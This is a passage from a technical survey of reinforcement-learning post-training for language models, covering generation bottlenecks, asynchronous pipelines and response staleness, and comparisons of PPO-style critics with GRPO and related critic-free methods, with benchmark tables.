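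The first two papers both used verl, GRPO and a limit of 16,000 tokens, but their shares for mathematics are 72% and 91%. Response length probably explains part of the gap. In Gao and colleagues' tests, three quarters of the responses were at most about 1,100 tokens long, whereas in one of He and colleagues' runs the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

A few very long responses account for much of the generation time. In tests by Gao et al., the longest response was 25 to 32 times as long as the median. He et al. found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation stage. In one workload described in *Seer*, nearly half of the stage passed with only a few responses still running.

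When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of generation GPUs from 16 to 32, generation took only about 19% less time, because each additional copy of the model reads the same weights but serves fewer responses. They estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, generation would still take 216 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for training on eight GPUs.

### Shortening the wait with current weights

A pipeline can use the waiting time without training on responses generated with older weights. *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced RLHFuse, which overlaps work in two places.

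The first overlap is between generation and preparation. When only a few responses remain unfinished, RLHFuse moves them and their KV caches to a small number of GPUs. This hardly slows generation, because reading the weights takes the same time whatever the batch size. The other GPUs start the reference, critic and reward passes for the finished responses. In tests with two pairs of model sizes, switching worked best when about 20% of the responses were unfinished.

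The second overlap is in training. With pipeline parallelism, GPUs that hold later layers wait for the first results, and those that hold earlier layers wait for the gradients to come back. With N pipeline stages and M small batches, the idle share is:

```
(N − 1) / (N − 1 + M)
```

With 16 of each, the GPUs are idle 48% of the time. RLHFuse runs the critic's pipeline in the opposite direction through the same GPUs, so that each model uses GPU time the other leaves idle. In one case, training a 65-billion-parameter actor and a 33-billion-parameter critic took no longer than training the actor alone.

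On 256 GPUs, RLHFuse was up to 3.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. Zhong and colleagues also compared it with their own software without the two overlaps, and found that the overlaps alone made it 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

The gain is likely to be smaller for GRPO, which has no critic to train and no critic pass to overlap with other work. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, scoring took 5% to 13% of the time, so overlapping it completely would make training at most 1.05 to 1.15 times as fast. Their remedy, tail batching, groups the long responses together. In most rounds, the generator starts 160 prompts with ten responses each and keeps the first 128 prompts to reach eight finished responses. The other 32 prompts go into a queue. After four rounds, the queue holds 128 prompts, and the generator runs them in one long round without keeping only the first to finish.

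Tail batching alone made training 1.48 times as fast on code, and the full RollPacker system was 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as verl. In a short round, tail batching discards the two slowest responses to each accepted prompt. These are usually the longest, so the actor learns from a sample biased towards short responses. Gao and colleagues argue that the method changes only the order of the training data, which is true of the prompts but not of the responses. The bias may be small, since accuracy during training was nearly the same as with ordinary synchronous training.

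*TAILROLL* describes another approach, which includes moving unfinished responses between generators to balance the load. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the approach cut generation time from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds per iteration and total iteration time from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds.

Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the generator has to read the weights. A method that needs little compute guesses several tokens in advance, and the actor checks them all in one forward pass. Because the actor accepts or rejects each guess according to its own probabilities, the responses follow the same distribution as in ordinary decoding. RhymeRL, by He et al., takes the guesses from the actor's earlier responses to the same prompt, where 75% to 95% of the tokens were reusable. The full system was up to 2.6 times as fast as existing methods, but part of that gain comes from generating with weights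 that are one step old.

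## What happens when generation and training run at the same time?

In a synchronous pipeline, the trainer waits for the longest response in the batch, and the generator then waits for the trainer. An asynchronous pipeline runs both at once on separate GPUs. This wastes less time, but the trainer learns from responses generated by older versions of the actor.

In the timelines below, the generator has four slots and each update needs four responses. One response takes 12 minutes, the others take 3 minutes each, and an update takes 4. Each column is one minute, digits show which version of the weights is generating, letters show which batch the trainer is working on, and dots show idle time.

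```
Synchronous
Slots 1-3   000.............111....2
Slot 4      000000000000....111....2
Trainer     ............AAAA...BBBB.

Asynchronous
Slots 1-3   000000000000111222333333
Slot 4      000000000000111222333333
Trainer     ......AAAABBBBCCCCDDDDEE
```

In the synchronous pipeline, three slots finish after 3 minutes and sit idle for 13. In the asynchronous one, each slot starts a new response as soon as it finishes the previous one, and the trainer starts whenever it has four responses. The asynchronous trainer completes four updates in 22 minutes, while the synchronous trainer completes its second at minute 23.

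If every response has its own slot, waiting for the longest one wastes this share of the generation capacity:

```
(longest − average) / longest
```

This share is 56% for the first synchronous batch. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated a share of more than 74% at step 20 of a mathematics run. By step 100 it had grown to 88.5%, because the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the average one had 3,536.

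### How staleness builds up

A response's staleness is the number of weight updates between the policy that generated it and the policy trained on it. The long response in the timeline began with version 0. If the trainer takes responses in the order they finish, it uses this one in batch C, when the actor is at version 2, so its staleness is 2. Many systems set a bound K:

```
trainer's version − response's version ≤ K
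```

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, divide staleness into two parts:

```
generation staleness = mean over tokens( version at completion

− version that wrote the token )
waiting staleness    = version at use − version at completion
```

The long response finishes at minute 12, when the trainer has reached version 1. It therefore gains 1 during generation and 1 while waiting.

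Generation staleness grows with response length, and waiting staleness grows with the backlog. From minute 12, the slots finish four responses every 3 minutes, but the trainer uses only four every 4 minutes, so finished responses pile up and wait longer and longer. The surplus doesn't speed up training, because the trainer is already constantly busy.

Values of K are hard to compare between systems because the number of updates per version varies. Hu and colleagues' system made 16 updates before it sent out new weights, so K = 3 allows responses from 48 updates ago. In Li and colleagues' mathematics runs with Qwen3-8B, every update produced a new version.

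### When new weights arrive in the middle of a response

Version 1 of the weights is ready at minute 10, when the long response still needs 2 minutes. The pipeline can discard the response, continue it with the new weights, or finish it with the old ones.

Discarding is the simplest option, but it biases the data towards short responses and distorts group comparisons. If response 4 of the running example is the long one, discarding it lowers GRPO's advantage for response 2 from +0.63 to +0.27 and for response 3 from −0.63 to −1.34.

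Hu and colleagues argue that discarding also removes the most useful data. In their logs, rewards varied most in groups with 4 to 11 correct responses out of 16, and GRPO learns from this variation. Responses in these groups were 26% to 34% longer than those in groups with 15 or 16 correct. But the longest responses came from groups with 1 to 3 correct, where the reward variance was less than half as high, so length is only a rough guide to usefulness.

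Continuing with the new weights makes the response slightly less stale. If the actor generates tokens at a constant speed, the last sixth of them come from version 1, and the average staleness falls from 2 to 1.83. However, the KV cache was computed with the old weights, so the generator has to reprocess all the text so far, which takes more compute the longer the response is.

When the generator switches to new weights partway through a response, the response doesn't come from any single policy. Hu and colleagues treat this as a departure from standard RL that needs correction. Their objection is weaker if the generator records each token's log-probability, because these values still give a valid importance ratio for every token, provided that the timing of the switch doesn't depend on the response's content.

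Finishing responses with the old weights avoids both problems, but some GPUs have to keep those weights, and long responses become as stale as the bound allows.

### From one-step overlap to several versions

*Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), by Noukhovitch and colleagues, describes an early design for running generation and training at the same time. Hu and colleagues class it with methods that generate the next batch, usually with weights one version old, while the trainer works on the last one. Training then adds no time to the iteration, but generation takes as long as before. If every batch contained a 12-minute response, an iteration would take 12 minutes instead of 16, and three slots would still be idle for 9 of those 12 minutes.

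AReaL (2025) dropped the requirement to finish a whole batch before training. According to Li and colleagues, it limits how far generation can run ahead of training, trains on the oldest responses first, and lets one response span several versions of the actor. Its decoupled loss clips only the ratio of the current actor to the old policy and corrects separately for the behaviour policy, as the remedies for training-inference mismatch do. In AReaL, the behaviour policy differs from the old policy mainly because its weights are older.

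DORA, the system that Hu and colleagues built at Meituan, uses the same version of the weights for the whole of each response. Different groups of GPUs hold different versions, and the software starts more prompts than one update needs, so the trainer can begin before the slowest responses finish. As an old version's responses run out, a scheduler loads the newest weights onto most of that version's GPUs and moves the remaining responses to other GPUs that still hold the old version. The KV cache is still valid there, so the software copies it instead of recomputing it. In a test, this cut average generation time from 183 to 166 seconds.

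Hu and colleagues measured DORA's speed with Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, using H800 GPUs.

| GPUs | Tokens per second | Compared with synchronous training | Compared with continuing on new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 23,327 | 1.65 times | 1.17 times |
| 128 | 34,135 | 2.12 times | 1.11 times |

Most of the gain comes from not waiting for long responses, a wait that the simpler method in the last column also avoids. The speed-up is larger on 128 GPUs partly because synchronous training scaled badly. Doubling the GPUs made it only about 14% faster, compared with 46% for DORA. The figures average five iterations from a checkpoint that Hu and colleagues chose because its response lengths were very uneven.

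The DORA paper also describes training a mixture-of-experts model with about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 accelerators. It reports generation up to 6.2 times as fast, training 2 to 4 times as fast overall, and no loss of quality, but it gives no scores from a synchronous run of the same model.

### Filtering out stale responses

PACE, the method Li and colleagues propose, discards finished responses when too many are waiting. If the pool holds N responses and the target is N_tar, the intended rejection rate is (N − N_tar) / N, smoothed over recent steps. With 200 responses and a target of 150, the rate before smoothing is 25%.

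Rejecting the oldest responses would mostly remove long ones, which tend to come from hard problems. PACE therefore also measures how much the actor has changed on the text in question. When new weights arrive, the generator recomputes the log-probabilities of the unfinished text and averages their absolute differences from the recorded ones. The software ranks this average among recent ones as q, a number from 0 to 1, and calculates:

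```
F     = q^γ / ( q^γ + (1 − q)^γ )

score = waiting staleness + F · generation staleness
```

The responses with the highest scores are removed first. If two responses each gained 4 in age during generation and 1 while waiting, then with γ = 2, the one with q = 0.3 scores 1.6 and the one with q = 0.9 scores 4.95. By age alone, both would score 5.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the second experiment, the models could run code.

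| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| PACE, ranking without waiting staleness | 36.15% | 44.18% |
| PACE, ranking by age alone | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| PACE | 41.29% | 47.91% |

Unfiltered asynchronous training lost 5 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, and PACE recovered both losses. All three versions of PACE use the same rule for how much to reject, so the differences between their scores with Qwen3-8B come from which responses they reject. The results don't show that PACE is better than synchronous training, because its lead in the first experiment is only 0.2 points and each figure comes from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, chosen by its average on these same benchmarks.

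### Replaying recent responses

PACE suits a trainer with too many responses. When generation is the slower side, the trainer may instead have too few. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, let it reuse responses that it has already trained on. Three settings limit the risk:

- σ caps the share of replayed responses in a batch.
- τ reduces their weight in the loss.
- δ caps their staleness.

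If a share λ of the batch is replayed, its share of the gradient's weight is:

```
τλ / (1 − λ + τλ)
```

With σ and τ both at 0.5, replayed responses can make up half of the batch but at most a third of the weight.

The limits matter because simply reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses slowed Qwen3-4B's learning and lowered its final performance. When new weights arrive, ReFlow pauses unfinished responses and then continues them with the new weights. It can also move GPUs between generation and training within seconds, whereas restarting the software for a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs would take about six minutes.

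Tian and colleagues report up to 2.06 times the throughput of other synchronous and asynchronous systems on clusters of up to 128 GPUs, with comparable or better model performance. If that throughput counts replayed responses as new ones, it overstates training progress, because the actor usually learns less from a second pass over a response than from a new response.

### How staleness affects convergence

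*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses how stale responses affect GRPO. Its method weights each response by an importance ratio, which is the probability of the whole response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This keeps the gradient correct on average, however old the response is, but makes it noisy. Clipping the ratios reduces some of the noise but introduces bias.

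Their first result shows how both problems slow training. With learning rate η and N updates, the average squared size of the true gradient, which should approach zero, is at most of the order of:

```
1/(ηN)  +  η · (mean squared size of the estimate)
        +  (bias of the estimate)²
```

If a limit on the ratios controls the middle term, staleness affects only the bias. He and colleagues therefore looked for a method that keeps the same control with less bias. TIC-GRPO, an earlier method, drops every response whose ratio exceeds 1 + ε. Their method, group-mass capping (GMC-GRPO), limits the group's average ratio to 1 + ε and scales all responses in the group by the same factor. The table shows a hypothetical group with ε = 0.28, the value used in their experiments.

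| Response | Ratio | Weight in TIC-GRPO | Weight in GMC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.28 |

The bound on the bias is proportional to the drop in the average, which is 1.0 for TIC-GRPO and 0.22 for GMC-GRPO. Group-mass capping also keeps the direction of the group's gradient, because it shrinks all four contributions equally.

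For GMC-GRPO, the full bound is of the order of:

```
1/(ηN) + (1 + ε) · η + η⁴ · D₄ · (1 + ε)³ / [ln(1 + 2ε)]²
```

D₄ is the average fourth power of the staleness, so doubling the staleness of every response makes the last term 16 times as large. Halving the learning rate cancels the increase. Longer runs use lower learning rates, so their responses can also be staler without slowing the rate of convergence. With 16 times as many updates, the staleness can be about 2.8 times as large.

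TIC-GRPO has the same bound but with ln(1 + ε) − ε/(1 + ε) in the square brackets, which makes the last term about 250 times as large at ε = 0.28. Both bounds are upper limits, so the real difference may be much smaller. The proof assumes that all responses in a group are equally stale and that the system never drops late ones, so it doesn't cover filters like PACE.

### Why groups suit asynchrony badly

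GRPO can't calculate any advantage until the slowest response in the group has finished. If 5% of responses are very long, 34% of groups of 8 contain at least one, and so do 56% of groups of 16. The other responses in those groups become staler while they wait. If the pipeline starts the responses at different times or continues them with new weights, the group also mixes versions of the actor. Its mean score then combines scores from different policies, which makes it a less accurate baseline. DORA avoids the mixing by using the same version to generate all the responses to a prompt, but it still has to wait for the slowest.

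The theory of He and colleagues supports using large groups. When the importance ratios stay within fixed limits, the staleness term shrinks in proportion to G^(−2/5), where G is the group size, so going from 8 to 16 responses cuts it by 24%. However, the calculation holds staleness fixed, even though larger groups take longer to complete.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give up groups entirely. Their method, SAO, samples one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. Without a group it needs another baseline, so it brings back the critic, with several changes:

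- The critic gets two updates for each update of the actor.
- Its attention layers stay frozen, because their gradients made training unstable.
- It trains on much more data before RL begins.
- When an agent calls a tool, GAE skips the tool's output and links the last token of one action to the first token of the next.

SAO also clips more strictly than standard PPO. It divides each token's current probability by the one the generator recorded and drops the token if this ratio falls outside fixed limits, which were 0.7 and 6 in the mathematics runs. With those limits, SAO drops a token with a ratio of 10 and a negative advantage, which standard PPO clipping would keep.

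Hou and colleagues tested SAO with Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems with Python and on software tasks.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 80.4% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | Not reported |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |
| One response, with a running mean instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% | Not reported |

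GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its row shows its last scores before the collapse. Most of SAO's improvement over GRPO on mathematics comes from the clipping. Replacing groups with single responses and a critic added about 4 points, which is roughly one question on AIME. Some of those points may come from a greater variety of prompts, because each batch had 128 responses, and SAO's came from 128 prompts while GRPO's came from 16.

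The last row shows that one response per prompt isn't enough without a good baseline. That version used the mean of a prompt's eight most recent rewards as its baseline, and barely improved on the starting model. Hou and colleagues report that Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. They give no speed-up figure.

### How much staleness training can tolerate

These experiments cover very different amounts of staleness. Some come from working asynchronous pipelines, while He and colleagues simulated the delays.

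| Experiment | Staleness | Delays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Up to 1 or 3 versions of 16 updates | Real | Training reward close to synchronous over 100 steps, but slower to rise with 3 than with 1 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Up to 8 updates | Real | Slower early learning, most clearly at 8 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 128 updates | Simulated, fixed | MATH-500: GRPO 35.3%, TIC-GRPO 55.4%, GMC-GRPO 59.0% |
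| He and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | About 141 updates on average | Simulated, longer for long responses | Average of six tests: GRPO 36.1%, TIC-GRPO 58.0%, GMC-GRPO 59.6% |

With no delay, He and colleagues' three methods ended at about the same accuracy on MATH-500, so the gap in the third row comes from staleness. A delay of 128 is a large part of those 800-update runs. The simulations ran on one or two GPUs and are best read as a stress test of the loss functions, not as evidence about speed.

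Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that staleness of up to 3 versions causes almost no loss of quality. In their logs, fresh responses were correct 58.9% of the time and responses one version old 55.6%. The gap nearly vanished when they compared groups of similar difficulty. But they measured difficulty by the share of correct responses, the same quantity they were comparing, so the gap had to shrink. The comparison also measures the quality of stale responses, not how well the actor learns from them.

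Allowing more staleness also brings diminishing gains in speed, as Tian and colleagues point out. In the timeline at the start, the trainer is never idle after minute 6, so a looser bound would make its data older without speeding up training.

A faster step doesn't guarantee faster learning either. On six GPUs, Li and colleagues measured 97.0 seconds per step for synchronous training, 26.2 for unfiltered asynchronous training and 28.2 for PACE. The unfiltered version was 3.7 times as fast per step as synchronous training but didn't reach the same accuracy within 300 steps. PACE matched the synchronous accuracy with 47.1% less GPU time, which is a speed-up of 1.9 times, compared with 3.4 times per step. The main runs used 16 GPUs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. DORA's and ReFlow's headline speed-ups are throughput figures, so their speed-ups in reaching a given accuracy could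 also be smaller.

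## Does training without a critic cost anything?

PPO and Safe-RLHF train a critic, while ReMax, RLOO and GRPO do not. The table compares the five methods in their original forms. Its last row gives the advantages for response 1 of the running example.

| | PPO | Safe-RLHF | ReMax | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 sampled, 1 greedy | 2 or more | 2 or more, often 16 |
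| Models in memory | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Models trained | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline | Critic's values | Values from two critics | Greedy response's score | Mean of the other responses | Mean of the group |
| Advantage | Per token | Per token | Per response, before the KL penalty | Per response | Per response |
| KL penalty | In the reward | Half in the reward, half in the cost | In the reward | In the reward | In the loss |
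| Actor loss | Clipped ratio times advantage | The same for reward and cost, plus a pretraining loss | Minus advantage times log-probability | Minus advantage times log-probability | Clipped ratio times advantage, plus the KL penalty |
| Critic loss | Squared error | Two squared errors | None | None | None |
| Response 1 | 1.831, 1.422, 0.960 | 0.5 for the first token | 1 | 2.667 | 1.265 |

The model counts can be lower in practice. For example, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) notes that PPO's actor and critic may share parameters.

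The advantages in the last row are on different scales. PPO, ReMax and RLOO measure them in points of reward, but from different baselines. GRPO measures them in standard deviations of the group's scores. The Safe-RLHF figure assumes a multiplier of 1 and a cost advantage of 0.8.

The overall size of the gradient matters less than how a method divides it among responses and tokens. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) points out that popular optimisers such as AdamW make updates largely independent of the gradient's size. Within this group, RLOO divides the gradient in the same proportions as GRPO, and only the methods with a critic can favour one token of response 1 over another because of what it contributed to the score.

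### The case for and against a critic

Suppose a 2,000-token solution goes wrong at token 1,200. An accurate critic might predict a 70% chance of success just before the mistake and 10% just after it, which gives token 1,200 a one-step error of −0.6. GRPO gives the same negative advantage to all 2,000 tokens, including the 1,199 sound ones before the mistake. Sound steps also appear in correct solutions, where they get positive advantages, so the penalties on them cancel on average, but they make the gradient noisier.

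A critic also needs only one response per prompt, so the same number of responses covers more prompts.

Using a critic means training a second model, which took up 126 of PPO's 280 GB in the earlier calculation for 7-billion-parameter models. The critic's values can also be wrong, partly because, as *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes, it has only one final reward per response to learn from. VinePPO avoids both problems by generating several continuations from points inside a response and averaging their rewards, as *Le Critique* (2026) describes, but this requires still more generation.

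*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that group baselines are generally not enough to replace a critic in other areas of RL. It also notes that even REINFORCE works unexpectedly well on language models, so results from robots and games may not carry over.

### Why critics failed in long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary PPO on competition mathematics (*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, 2025). The responses became much shorter soon after training began, and the model scored only 5.6% on AIME. They blame two practices carried over from earlier RLHF: starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, and setting λ to 0.95 in GAE.

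A critic copied from a reward model starts with values that are too low early in the response and rise towards the end, whatever the text. GAE counts each rise as a better-than-expected result, which increases the token's advantage. If the values rise by 0.01 per token, GAE with λ = 0.95 adds about 0.2 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only about 0.08 to that of a token ten places from the end. Yuan and colleagues found this bias towards early tokens in their runs and concluded that it made the actor more likely to produce short responses.

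Setting λ to 0.95 causes a different problem. The final score hardly reaches the early tokens of a long response, which weakens the actor's signal there. It also makes the critic's training target unreliable, because the return for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, including any errors in them.

The paper's method, VC-PPO, has one fix for each problem. Value pretraining trains the critic before RL begins, using the final rewards of responses from a frozen actor. Decoupled GAE uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and keeps a lower λ for the actor's advantages. With λ = 1, each target is the sum of the later rewards.

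| Method, with an 8,000-token context | AIME |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The third row matches another of their runs on three of four scores. Both λs were 1 in that run, so they were probably both 1 in the third row too. If so, the row shows that a lower λ helps the actor, but not how much a higher one helps the critic.

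Under this scheme, errors in the critic's later predictions still bias the actor's gradient when λ is below 1. Yuan and colleagues claim that an arbitrary critic adds no bias, but this is true only of the prediction used as the baseline.

### VAPO and later repairs

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made five more changes. One of them, length-adaptive GAE, sets the actor's λ separately for each response:

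```
λ = 1 − 1 / (α · response length)
```

The paper sets α = 0.05, which makes λ 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token one. The weight on a later error then halves every 3.5% or so of the response, instead of every 13.5 tokens. The next table shows how much removing each change from the full method lowered the AIME 2024 score.

| Change removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
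| Value pretraining | 11% |
| Decoupled GAE | 33% |
| Length-adaptive GAE | 45% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 53% |
| Extra imitation loss on correct responses | 54% |
| 16 responses per prompt instead of 1 | 55% |

The critic's starting point and training target mattered most. Length-adaptive GAE gained 15 points even though it hardly restores the reward signal at the start of a response. The last token's error is weighted by about exp(−1/α) in the first token's advantage, which is about two billionths when α = 0.05. Later projects rely less on the critic. Hou and colleagues used α = 1.5 for SAO, which raises the weight to 51%.

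*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports two more faults. One is that a critic's output layer can produce any number, even when every reward is 0 or 1. If the critic predicts 1.4 just before the last token of a correct solution, that token gets an advantage of −0.4, and training makes it less likely. The paper's method, BPCO, passes the output through a function that keeps it between the lowest and highest possible reward.

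The other fault is advantage normalisation. As the actor learns to solve its training problems, the advantages should shrink, and so should the updates. But normalisation divides the advantages by their standard deviation, and when that is small, the division amplifies the remaining noise to the scale of a full advantage. BPCO therefore doesn't normalise the advantages.

In the same experiments, the actor's loss caused at least one collapse that had seemed to come from the critic. On 1,460 problems that the starting model could already solve, PPO collapsed even with λ = 1, when the advantages don't include the critic's predictions for later tokens. Training became stable once Qi, Zhou and Lee replaced PPO's limits on the ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability.

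They also warn that explained variance, a common measure of how well the critic's values fit their targets, can be misleading. With λ = 0.99, the targets contained the critic's own predictions, so explained variance rose almost to its maximum even though training was unstable.

### Single answers that a program can check

Most comparisons use mathematics problems with one response and one checkable answer. Yuan and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-32B and report these AIME 2024 scores:

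| Source | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 16,000-token context | 48.8% (VC-PPO) | 38.9% (GRPO) |
| Yue and colleagues | 60% (VAPO) | 50% (DAPO) |

Both leads are about 10 points, but neither measures the effect of the critic alone. VC-PPO's lead depends on how good the GRPO run was. Other developers' GRPO scores with this base model range from 30% to 47%, a wider gap than VC-PPO's lead, although the training data also differed. Outside mathematics, VC-PPO scored about the same as GRPO, with 48.8% against 49.4% on GPQA's science questions and 12.8% against 12.6% on Codeforces.

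Part of VAPO's lead over DAPO comes from its imitation loss, which DAPO doesn't have. Without that loss, VAPO scored 54%. The DAPO score was taken from the earlier paper, not rerun, but DAPO's first author also worked on VAPO, so a poorly tuned baseline is less of a worry than usual. Yue and colleagues add that VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many steps, though each VAPO step includes training the critic. They also mention that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an earlier project, trained a critic on final rewards without VAPO's other changes and only matched GRPO and DAPO.

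Qi, Zhou and Lee controlled for more of the differences. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,300 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. BPCO sampled one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16, but both used the same total number of responses and the same actor loss. BPCO reached a higher training reward and scored higher on AIME 2025, though the paper shows these results as curves rather than final scores. The authors claim only that BPCO matches or exceeds the group baseline across all their mathematics experiments, which include 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. Because BPCO has to train a critic, equal numbers of responses don't mean equal computation.

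### The answer depends on the batch size

All these comparisons used one batch size per method. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. For mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-3B for 800 updates with three random seeds. PPO and GRPO used the same actor loss and the same number of responses per update, but PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled up to 16. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests. A higher α means PPO relies less on the critic's later predictions.

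| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

With small batches, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2 to 3 points. With batches of 1,024 responses or more, GRPO matched the PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily.

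Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction of the gradient. They compare each method's gradient with the true one, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two point the same way. For a batch of B responses, the average cosine is approximately:

```
c / √(1 + ν/B)
```

Here c is the cosine for an endless batch, and ν measures the noise. A biased critic lowers c, and a useful one lowers ν. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000:

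| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 16,384 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Adding responses averages out GRPO's noise but doesn't correct PPO's bias, so GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,170 responses. Wei and colleagues checked the formula only on two simulated control tasks, where it fitted closely. On the task that trains a running robot, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions. At 200 actions, two of the three PPO versions still outperformed GRPO with the largest batch.

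These results don't settle what the critic contributes. On the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 did almost exactly as well as with α = 1.5, so the critic seems to have helped as a baseline rather than through its later predictions. But in the VC-PPO experiments, raising the actor's λ from 0.99 to 1 cut the AIME score from 41.9% to 29.4%.

A more accurate critic didn't make a better actor either. Wei and colleagues gave their critic the reference answer and a worked solution, which the actor never received. This doesn't bias the baseline, because the reference material doesn't depend on the tokens the actor chooses. At the last token, this critic explained 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic, but the actors trained with the two critics differed by at most 0.3 points in average test score.

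Two studies of how RL scales offer evidence related to batch size, but neither directly tests the effect of a critic. According to Wei and colleagues, ScaleRL found that larger batches learn more slowly at first but reach a higher final performance. Developers who therefore use larger batches in long runs on mathematics will probably be using batch sizes at which GRPO has caught up. IsoCompute examined how the best allocation of responses changes with the budget. Wei and colleagues also cite an earlier study of batch size that covered both PPO and GRPO, but it used a different model for each.

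### Tasks with many steps

An agent can take dozens of turns in an episode and receive only one reward, so dividing the credit among the turns should matter more. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B for 200 updates to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns per episode. The table gives the average score on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite.

| Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
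|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO's lead was larger than in mathematics and held up to a larger batch size. With 128 episodes per update, PPO needed an estimated 91 GPU-hours and scored slightly higher than GRPO did with 512 episodes and 342 GPU-hours. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all of that added to this one run, PPO would have used only 41% as many GPU-hours as GRPO. But at 2,048 episodes, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

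Each of these results comes from one training seed. The critic also received the desired final state and the hidden tests that graded each task. Giving the critic such information made little difference in mathematics, but Wei and colleagues report no such check for terminal tasks.

SAO's gains from replacing groups with a critic came with 128 responses per update. The results of Wei and colleagues would also favour a critic at that size. The gains depended on training the critic carefully. When Hou and colleagues trained all of the critic's layers instead of freezing its attention layers, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 90.6%, below the 93.5% that GRPO reached with the same clipping. Accuracy on the harder BeyondAIME stayed above GRPO's.

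*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO and GRPO on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO often collapsed abruptly, while PPO was more stable. This is weak evidence for a critic, because the experiments started from the default GRPO implementation. Hou and colleagues' GRPO runs also collapsed until they changed the clipping. VAPO, which has a critic, collapsed even earlier in the same setting, after about 90 steps.

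The two groups disagree about whether the critic should give one value per turn or one per token. Li, Zhou and colleagues got better results with one per turn. They argue that a tool's output arrives as a block, which disrupts a critic that works token by token. Hou and colleagues got better results with one value per token on mathematics with Python. After 400 steps, this method scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 87.3% and 85.8% for two versions with one value per turn. It skips the tool's output, which removes the problem that Li, Zhou and colleagues describe. The turns also contained long reasoning, and a single value can't show which part of it went wrong.

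### Preference rewards

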